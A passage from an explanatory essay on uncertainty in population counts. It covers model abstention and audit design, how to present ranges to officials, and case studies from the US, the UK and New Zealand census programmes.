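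The effect on the population count depends on what the city records after a failed visit. Suppose ordinary homes have 2.5 residents on average and unusual ones have 4, so the true population is 26,500. Suppose also that the model's errors cancel out among ordinary homes, but each wrong answer for an unusual home misses one person. If the city records nobody where visits fail, it misses 900 of the 4,000 people in unusual homes, or 22.5%. If it fills in 2.5 people, the average for ordinary homes, it misses 375, or 9.4%. If it fills in 4, the average for unusual homes, it misses 60. The last figure assumes that homes where visits failed are like those where they succeeded, which may not be true of crowded homes with wary residents.

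Abstaining more often wouldn't necessarily help. With the strict threshold and the same failure rates, the final error for ordinary homes falls slightly, to 2.9%, but for unusual homes it rises to 29.5%, because the extra referrals replace answers that were wrong 17.5% of the time with visits that fail 30% of the time. The number of visits also rises, from 1,600 to 3,600.

The scoring rule above leaves out both the cost of a visit and the chance that it fails. Let *w* be the cost of a wrong count, *v* the cost of a visit and *f* the chance of failure. Answering has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *w*, and a visit has one of *v* + *f* × *w*. The cheaper choice is to answer when

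*p* > 1 − *f* − *v* / *w*.

If a wrong count costs ten times as much as a visit, the city should accept answers above 85% confidence for ordinary homes, but above only 60% for unusual ones. The formula minimises cost given the city's interviewers, so the city would accept worse answers for the people those interviewers serve worst. If an agency used it without trying to reduce *f*, poor fieldwork would keep making the count less accurate for those people.

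### Holding out whole regions and groups

Before doing any new fieldwork, an agency can test abstention on cases whose answers it already knows. It can leave out a whole region, fit the model and set the threshold on the other regions, and then apply both to the omitted region. It repeats this for each region. A random split would be too easy a test, as it was for the Papua New Guinea model.

The number of regions matters more here than the number of homes. Suppose a model's error on the cases it answers is 3%, 4%, 4%, 5% and 14% in five regions. The average is 6%, but the error in the next region could be close to 14%, and five results are too few to show how common such regions are. Publishing all five results would be more informative than publishing the average.

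The agency can do the same with a kind of home by removing all converted garages from the training data and then giving them to the model. If the answer rate for garages stays near 90% while the error rises sharply, the model's confidence doesn't reflect how unfamiliar they are. The test is still somewhat easier than real use, because it can only include garages that somebody has already found and counted.

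For each held-out region and group, the agency should plot the answer rate and the error together across thresholds. Sahoo and colleagues don't report a group's error if the model answered fewer than 25 of its cases, and they give an interval for the other groups. Even with 25 answers, five of them wrong, the 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 9% to 39%, which is probably too wide to decide whether records can replace visits.

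### Auditing answered and referred homes

Held-out data can't show how the model performs on this year's population, so the agency also needs field audits. For a random sample of homes where the model answered, experienced interviewers who haven't seen the model's answers would find out who lives there. This avoids the selective-labels problem that affected the 2020 census.

The agency must store the answers that the model withheld in order to audit referred homes. It can then compare those answers with the results of the visits to see whether abstaining helped. If the withheld answers for a group are wrong 20% of the time and visits fail 30% of the time, the agency should refer fewer of those homes or improve the visits. It must also make a second, more careful visit to some of the referred homes to measure how often the first visit was wrong.

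The audit has to be more accurate than the model it checks. If the model gets 3% of ordinary homes wrong and the auditors independently get 5% wrong, the two will disagree on nearly 8%, and the model's error rate will look more than twice as high as it is. Shared errors make the model look better than it is. If a family doesn't mention a lodger to the auditor and the lodger is also missing from the records, the audit will confirm a wrong answer.

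Neither kind of audit includes homes missing from the address list. The model can't abstain on a home the agency never gave it, so such homes don't affect its answer rate. To find them, the agency could pay a community organisation to list every dwelling in a random sample of small areas without seeing the official list. Suppose the listings imply that the invented city has another 250 unusual homes. Counting them lowers the model's answer rate for the group from 30% to 24% and raises the final error from 27% to about 42%.

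Community listings can be wrong too. Residents may exaggerate, as some may have done in the slum counts described earlier, and an unclear address can make an already listed home look new. A second team could check a sample of the additions. A list of doors is enough, so the organisation doesn't need to record names or ask about legal status.

### Why audits must be stratified

An agency with a limited budget might draw its audit at random from all the model's answers. That works for the overall error but not for a small group. To estimate an error rate *e* to within *d* either way with 95% confidence, the number of audited homes needs to be about

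*n* = 1.96² × *e* × (1 − *e*) / *d*².

For an error of 20% and a margin of 5 percentage points, *n* is 246. In the invented city, only 300 of the 8,400 answers are for unusual homes. A simple random audit would need about 6,900 homes, or 82% of the total, to include 246 unusual ones. A random audit of 500 homes would include about 18. If the model were wrong about four of those, the 95% interval for its error on unusual homes would run from 9% to 45%.

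A stratified audit samples each group separately. It could use 246 unusual homes and 280 ordinary ones, and 280 is enough to measure a 3% error rate to within 2 points. The agency must then weight the results by group size. Without weighting, the 526 audited homes would give an error rate of about 11%, when the true rate for all answers is 3.6%.

The formula assumes that the audited homes come from a much larger group. If the city only wants to know about these 300 homes, auditing 136 of them is enough. But an agency that wants to reuse the model next year or in another city should plan for the larger number.

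Failed audit visits add uncertainty that a larger sample can't remove. Suppose auditors try all 300 unusual homes and get a reliable answer at 210, and the model is wrong about 42 of those. Its error rate across all 300 could be anywhere from 14%, if it is right about all of the other 90, to 44%, if it is wrong about all of them. The agency should publish that range along with the 20% error rate among completed audits.

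Stratifying also requires the agency to know which homes are unusual before it draws the sample. It can judge this from the type of address, the language of the form or the quality of the records, but these signs are imperfect. For example, a family in a converted garage may have an ordinary address. The agency should therefore audit some homes that look ordinary too, and check how many belong in another group.

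### The burden of visits

Referral sends officials disproportionately to unusual homes, whose residents are the most likely to fear a visit. In the invented city, 70% of unusual homes get a visit because the model abstains, compared with 10% of ordinary homes. The stratified audit, the design that gives the best statistics, would also send officials to 246 of the 300 unusual homes that the model answered. In total, they would visit 946 of the 1,000 unusual homes, or 95%, compared with 1,180 of the 9,000 ordinary ones, or 13%.

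For people who fear deportation or eviction, a visit could do more harm than a wrong count. If an audit leads people to move or stop filing taxes, it also makes the next count less accurate.

This is a good argument against repeated visits and against audits by an agency that might share its data with immigration or housing enforcement, but a weaker one against all audits. Without audits, officials may assume that the 3.6% error among the model's answers applies to everyone, and the unusual group may lose money or representation because of errors nobody measured. The people who bear the burden of an audit should therefore have a say in whether it is worthwhile.

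An agency can reduce the burden by spreading the audit over many cities and several years, so that no neighbourhood gets a large share of the visits. It can also send interviewers whom residents already trust, keep the audit records separate from other government files, and accept a refusal the first time. Each of these measures has a drawback. Pooling several years, for example, means it takes longer to notice that a model has become worse. If a safe visit isn't possible, the agency should classify the home as "unknown" instead of lowering the threshold until the model produces an estimate.

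Even a careful audit will miss some people, because those on no official list may also live behind a door that a community lister doesn't notice, or ask their hosts not to mention them. The audit can find some of the people the model missed, but it can't measure the error for people whom the model's sources, the interviewers and the listers all miss.

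## What should officials be shown with an uncertain count?

Many public programmes use a population estimate to decide who gets money. Suppose a ministry pays a grant to every district with more than 50,000 people, and one district has an estimated population of 49,000 with a 95% range of 45,500 to 52,500. An official who sees only the estimate of 49,000 will refuse the grant and may not realise how close the decision was. If the error follows a bell curve, the range implies a standard deviation of about 1,790 people and a 29% chance that the district has more than 50,000.

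Whether 29% is enough depends on the harm each mistake would do. If wrongly refusing a district is three times as harmful as wrongly paying one, the ministry should pay whenever the chance is above 25%. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, it should refuse.

The 29% chance of qualifying also depends on the estimate being right on average. If the records and models behind it leave out 2% of residents, the best estimate becomes 50,000 and the chance rises to 50%. If they leave out 6%, the chance is 87%. The 95% range doesn't account for such omissions.

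### What each kind of warning reveals

An agency can attach several kinds of information to a count, and each helps with a different kind of error.

| What officials see | What it reveals | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| 95% range | Chance error in samples and in the model's inputs | People missing from every source |
| Range under stated assumptions | How much the count depends on something nobody has measured | Errors outside those assumptions |
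| Quality grade | Known problems, including some that are hard to quantify | The size and direction of the error |
| Share imputed or taken from records | How much of the count doesn't come from residents' answers | Whether those entries are right |
| Warning that an area is unlike the training data | A risk that the model is extrapolating badly | Whether the estimate is too high or too low |
| Withheld figure | That the agency considers the figure unfit to publish | How large the group might be |

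A 95% range is most useful when the agency lists the errors it includes. Otherwise officials may take it as a limit on the total error. That was a mistake in Papua New Guinea, where a later census fell far outside the modelled estimate's 3% margin.

A range based on stated assumptions needs different wording. If the agency thinks the estimate leaves out between 2% and 6% of residents, the best estimate lies between 50,000 and about 52,100. That range isn't a 95% interval, and its midpoint isn't necessarily the most likely value. The agency should also say where the 2% and 6% came from.

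Grades are easy to read and can reflect problems that no formula includes, such as a badly translated question. But an official can't use a grade of "moderate" to work out the chance that a district has more than 50,000 people. A census may also deserve a high grade for total population and a low one for informal workers, so a single grade for the whole census isn't much help.

The share of people whom the agency imputed or took from records does not measure error, because records can be more accurate than a neighbour's answer, as they seem to have been for some homes in the 2020 US census. The share is most informative when the agency reports it by group. For example, if records and imputation supplied 18% of a district's overall count but 55% of its count for converted garages, officials would know to send interviewers to the garages.

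An agency can issue warnings about unfamiliar areas before it has measured any error. It can check, for example, whether the training data include any area with similar housing. This check won't catch a district that looks ordinary in the data but has many families sharing homes.

Withholding a figure prevents people from relying on it, but they may then use an older figure or treat the group as if it didn't exist. The reason for a blank cell also matters, because agencies withhold some figures when the data are poor and others when a small count could identify someone. In the United States, more figures may soon be withheld for privacy. Data Rescue Project's *The Government Just Banned Math (only mildly hyperbolic)* reports a Commerce Department policy that effectively bans using random noise to protect privacy in census products, in favour of coarser figures. Merging small areas or categories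 can also protect privacy, but a small community may then disappear from the tables even if its count is accurate.

### What uncertain counts do to school funding

Funding formulas usually use one figure and take no account of these warnings. In *Policy Impacts of Statistical Uncertainty and Privacy*, Steed examined the effects on Title I, the federal programme that funds US school districts with many children from low-income families. Steed treated the official allocation as correct and calculated how much it would have changed if the poverty estimates had come out differently.

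1. Take the official estimate of the number of children in poverty in each district.
2. Draw an alternative figure from a bell curve centred on that estimate.
3. Run the funding formula on the alternative figures and compare each district's money with its official allocation.

The study also simulated differential privacy, which adds random noise to published data so that nobody can work out a particular person's answers. Many users of US census data had objected to this noise, but errors already in the data caused much more money to be misallocated than the noise did, and they particularly disadvantaged marginalised groups.

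In *Technical Comment on "Policy impacts of statistical uncertainty and privacy"*, Cui, Gong and colleagues objected that the original paper's estimator was inadmissible, meaning that another estimator would never do worse and would sometimes do better. They also found an inconsistency in its probability model. In *Response to comment on Policy impacts of statistical uncertainty and privacy*, Steed, Acquisti and colleagues (2023) called the proposed change a valuable improvement and explained that they had simulated errors around the official figures because nobody knows the true number of children in poverty.

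The simulation therefore leaves out systematic error. If the official figure for a district omits 200 children, the simulated figures will be centred on a number 200 too low. The study is good evidence that ordinary data error matters, but it doesn't show how much money districts lose because of uncounted children.

Changing the formula can help. Steed found that policy reforms could reduce the unequal effects of both data error and privacy noise. Suppose the invented grant is worth $1 million and the ministry replaces the cut-off with a payment that rises steadily from nothing at 45,000 people to $1 million at 55,000. The district with an estimate of 49,000 would get $400,000, and an error of one standard deviation would change its payment by about $179,000. Under the old rule, a smaller error could determine whether the district got the full $1 million or nothing.

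The ministry could also average three years of estimates. If the errors were independent from year to year, this would reduce the standard deviation from 1,790 people to about 1,030. It wouldn't correct for residents who were left out of the count every year.

### Does showing uncertainty reduce trust?

Agencies may worry that people will stop trusting a number if they see how uncertain it is. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). Some people saw a figure on a subject such as immigration alone, while others saw it with a numerical range or a verbal statement that it was uncertain.

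People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. This suggests an agency should write "between 45,500 and 52,500" instead of "there is some uncertainty around this estimate". It is also reasonable for people to have a little less confidence in a number that is uncertain.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger test, which used COVID-19 statistics and included 10,519 people in several countries. A numerical range may have slightly lowered trust in the number but didn't affect trust in the source.

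Research on the US census is less reassuring. boyd and Sarathy did fieldwork on the dispute over the Census Bureau's use of differential privacy and found that the dispute weakened stakeholders' trust in both the data and the Bureau. The switch to differential privacy had exposed limits in census data that many people hadn't noticed, and it left them unable to judge the quality of the new figures.

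These findings are compatible. Most people in the experiments had nothing to gain or lose from the number, while many census users depended on the data for money or political representation. The Bureau was also adding new error to figures that people had long treated as exact, rather than describing error already in them. The dispute is a reason for agencies to publish uncertainty routinely, before a controversy forces them to explain it.

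The experiments didn't test whether officials make better decisions when they see a range. There is less evidence on that, but a recent UK review shows what officials and other users find difficult.

### The UK's local population estimates

The official estimates for England and Wales start with the last census, then add births and arrivals and subtract deaths and departures. To estimate the uncertainty, ONS repeats this calculation 1,000 times with different plausible values for the census and for migration. The uncertainty builds up from year to year. In 2021, the 95% range was narrower than 5% of the population in more than 90% of local authorities. By 2025, this was true of only about half.

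The uncertainty also grows faster in some places than in others. York and Calderdale each have about 210,000 people, but moves within the UK are equivalent to 10–20% of York's population and 5–10% of Calderdale's. York's range has widened more as a result. An official in York who saw only a national accuracy figure would trust the local estimate too much.

ONS published these ranges in a July 2026 article, partly in response to the Office for Statistics Regulation. In *Mid-year population estimates for England and Wales* (2026), the regulator had set four requirements for the estimates to keep their accreditation. One was to explain uncertainty more prominently, especially for areas with many migrants or students, and in a way non-specialists could understand. Another was to give clearer guidance on which population estimate to use for which purpose.

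Users of the estimates told the regulator they generally trusted the national figures but had less confidence in the local ones. Many found the written guidance clear, but some had trouble reconciling the several population estimates that the UK office publishes. Part of their problem was choosing between estimates, and showing a range around each one wouldn't solve that.

Evidence suggests that the population estimates for Coventry, which has many students, count too many students arriving or too few leaving. The official method relies heavily on the addresses people give their doctors, which young people are often slow to update. Council tax records also showed empty homes that seemed inconsistent with the estimated growth. The error could affect housing plans, because projections of housing need start from the population estimates.

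The UK office told the Office for Statistics Regulation that it couldn't simply lower Coventry's figure. Local estimates have to add up to the national total, so it would have to raise the figure somewhere else without knowing where. That is a good reason not to adjust one city by hand, but it doesn't justify leaving the conflicting evidence out of the published table. A short note there could warn housing planners that council records point to a lower population.

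The July article does something similar for the whole country by separating uncertainty that statisticians can quantify from uncertainty they can't. The second kind includes future revisions, short-term residents whom the official definition excludes, and conflicts with other data. For example, school records have sometimes included more children aged 5 to 11 than the population estimates. The estimates should be slightly higher because they include children taught at home, so ONS is still working with the education department to explain the difference.

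### A more precise method that the UK did not adopt

The UK's Office for National Statistics had planned to replace its official method with one that makes more use of administrative records. It tested the new method by estimating the 2021 population without using that year's census, then comparing the results with estimates that did use it.

| Result for 2021 | Official method | Record-based method |
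|---|---|---|
| Range of errors across local authorities | −14% to +33% | −9% to +14% |
| Median size of local error | 1.47% | 1.29% |

The record-based method was better locally, but over the decade it was generally more biased for the national total. Its 95% ranges for 2016 were narrower in 97.6% of 58,140 groups defined by age, sex and local authority. ONS concluded that the method was more precise, but its evaluation did not report what share of the ranges contained the benchmark. Without that figure, officials can't tell whether the narrower ranges reflect better estimates or too much confidence.

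ONS (2026) announced in March that it would keep the established method. It couldn't yet explain why the new method's migration figures differed from the official ones, and it wasn't sure it would have a reliable supply of good administrative data. Users also needed to understand how a sudden change in the estimates would affect their funding models. If a funding formula uses a single number, a change of method can move money between areas even if their populations haven't changed. The government has commissioned a full census for 2031, which will provide a new check on both methods.

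### New Zealand's missing iwi figures

Stats NZ, New Zealand's national statistics office, withheld a figure from its 2018 census. One in six residents didn't complete a form, largely because operational failures made it difficult for many people to get one, according to the 2018 Census External Data Quality Panel. The response rate among Māori was much lower, at 68.2%, down from 88.5% in 2013, the NZ Herald reports. Stats NZ filled many of the gaps with other government data.

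Whether the results were good enough depended on their use. In Newshub's *Statistics Minister James Shaw admits some census data 'likely to be compromised'* (2019), the minister says that the combined data were good enough for redrawing electoral boundaries but that the data on iwi, or Māori tribes, were likely to be compromised. Records can show that someone lives in an electorate without showing which iwi that person belongs to.

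The independent panel, which later published separate assessments of each census variable, rated the ethnicity data "moderate" instead of "high". According to Science Media Centre's *Census 2018 external data quality panel reports*, the panel also warned that Stats NZ had not met its obligations on iwi data under the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori chiefs and the British Crown. Te Ao Māori News reports that Stats NZ head Liz MacPherson decided not to publish official iwi figures because too few Māori had responded.

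That decision kept poor figures from becoming official. But for many iwi, the census was the only reliable source of social and economic data, according to RNZ's *Census delay* (2019). The people the census had served worst therefore also lost the statistics they needed to plan services.

Stats NZ later worked with a group of iwi leaders to produce estimates and published them with limits on their use. This was better than publishing an ordinary official table or never publishing any figures. The leaders knew the communities well enough to help evaluate the estimates, and users could see that the figures weren't suitable for every purpose. For the 2023 census, the office released iwi data through Te Whata, a platform that iwi developed for their own use (Stats NZ, *Census Release Of Iwi Data A Significant Resource For Te Whata*).

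### What a records-based census would change

The New Zealand government wants to draw most of the census from administrative records. Under the *Data and Statistics (Census) Amendment Bill*, the statistics office would publish census data every year from 2030, using these records supported by an annual sample survey. More frequent figures would help officials who now rely on a count that may be several years old.

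The clearest warning in 2018 was that Stats NZ lacked forms from almost a third of Māori. A census made from records has no forms, so that warning would disappear. Stats NZ could instead publish, for each group, the share of annual survey respondents it can find in the records. This would help, but the calculation would still miss people who avoid both the survey and the records.

The survey would also have to supply details that records lack, and its ranges could be wide for small groups. Suppose an iwi has 2,000 members and the survey gets answers from a random 3% of them (an invented rate), or 60 people. If half said they spoke Māori at home, the 95% range for the iwi would be about 37% to 63%. Combining several years of answers would narrow the range but make recent changes harder to see.

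New Zealand's trade union federation points out in its submission, *Data and Statistics (Census) Amendment Bill* (NZCTU, 2026), that the government accepts in its own impact statement that the effects on different population groups will be uncertain until the design is further along. Cook and Seber argue in *Submission on Data and Statistics (Census) Amendment Bill* (2026) that counts would become more variable. Len Cook formerly led the national statistics offices of New Zealand and the UK.

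The disability organisation DPA also opposes the bill. In *Data and Statistics (Census) Amendment Bill 2026* (2026), it argues that a periodic census is the only method that reliably reaches people who don't appear in administrative systems. "Reliably" is too strong after the 2018 census, but a census form does give these people a chance to be counted, which a search of records can't.

The plan stalled in August 2026. *We may have a census after all* (Farrar, 2026) quotes a report in The Post that the change would need the support of three-quarters of MPs, because the census helps determine electoral boundaries, and that Labour and the Greens opposed it. *Data and Statistics (Census) Amendment Bill* (New Zealand Parliament, 2026) lists the bill, published on 31 July, at its second reading. After the plan stalled, *Despite funding concerns, Statistics NZ is expected to carry out a 2028* (interest.co.nz,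 2026) reported that the office was still expected to hold a census in 2028.

### The case for a single number

New Zealand's rule reflects a legitimate need for finality. Officials need one number to draw electoral boundaries and to decide whether a state gets seven seats or eight. If courts let every losing area argue for another value within its range, disputes might continue until the next census. Using a single figure also means that the same published rule applies to everyone.

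The US Census Bureau planned to use sampling in the 2000 census, both to follow up households that hadn't responded and to correct the undercount. In *Department of Commerce v. United States House of Representatives* (1999), the Supreme Court ruled that the Census Act prohibits sampling for the state totals that decide House seats.

In that ruling, the court interpreted a statute and didn't decide whether the Constitution forbids sampling. The same statute requires the government to use sampling for other purposes where it considers this feasible. In *Utah v. Evans* (2002), the court allowed the Bureau to fill in missing information about an address from a nearby one. This had added about 1.2 million people to the 2000 count, or 0.4%, and given North Carolina a seat that would otherwise have gone to Utah. So even the count used to divide seats can contain estimates.

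Funding formulas need a definite number, but the law can specify the central estimate and still let the agency publish its uncertainty. The law could also set a special rule for close cases, such as requiring a field check in any district whose range includes the cut-off. But this creates a new cut-off, since a district whose range ended at 49,900 would get no check, while one whose range ended at 50,100 would. The gradual payment described earlier avoids much of this problem.

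Officials can also misuse ranges. A mayor who wants the grant will quote the top, 52,500, and a treasury official who wants to save money will quote the bottom, 45,500. Suppose 100 districts have the same estimate and range, and their errors are independent. Their estimated total is 4.9 million, with a 95% margin of only 35,000, because many of the errors cancel. If every mayor claimed the top of the range, the total would be 5.25 million, which is 350,000 above the estimate, so the mayors couldn't plausibly all be right.

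The ministry can deal with this by deciding which figure its formula will use before anyone sees the results. But it shouldn't use the narrow national margin to dismiss every claim of an undercount. If the counts in all 100 districts miss 2% to 6% of their residents, those errors won't cancel, and the true total will be between 5.0 and 5.2 million.

The arguments for reporting a single number are strongest when the count is used in formulas and elections, but they don't justify hiding the uncertainty from an official who has to decide how many nurses to hire or where to send interviewers.

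### A table row for one district

The table below shows how an agency could present the district from the start of this section. The district's name and figures are invented. At the agency's request, a community organisation listed the residents of a few small areas, and the results suggest the estimate leaves out 2% to 6% of the population.

The row keeps this doubt separate from the 95% range because the two rest on different evidence. The agency can calculate the chance error from the design of its survey, but the figure for unseen residents depends on a few areas being typical of the whole district. One combined range would hide that assumption. The row also gives the chance of exceeding the grant's cut-off, so officials don't have to work it out.

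| District | Official estimate | 95% range, chance error only | Best estimate if 2–6% of residents are missing | Imputed or from records | Warnings | Chance of more than 50,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastvale | 49,000 | 45,500–52,500 | 50,000–52,100 | 18% overall; 55% in converted garages | No converted garages in the training data; number of informal workers withheld because of poor data | 29% if nobody is missing; 50–87% if 2–6% are missing |
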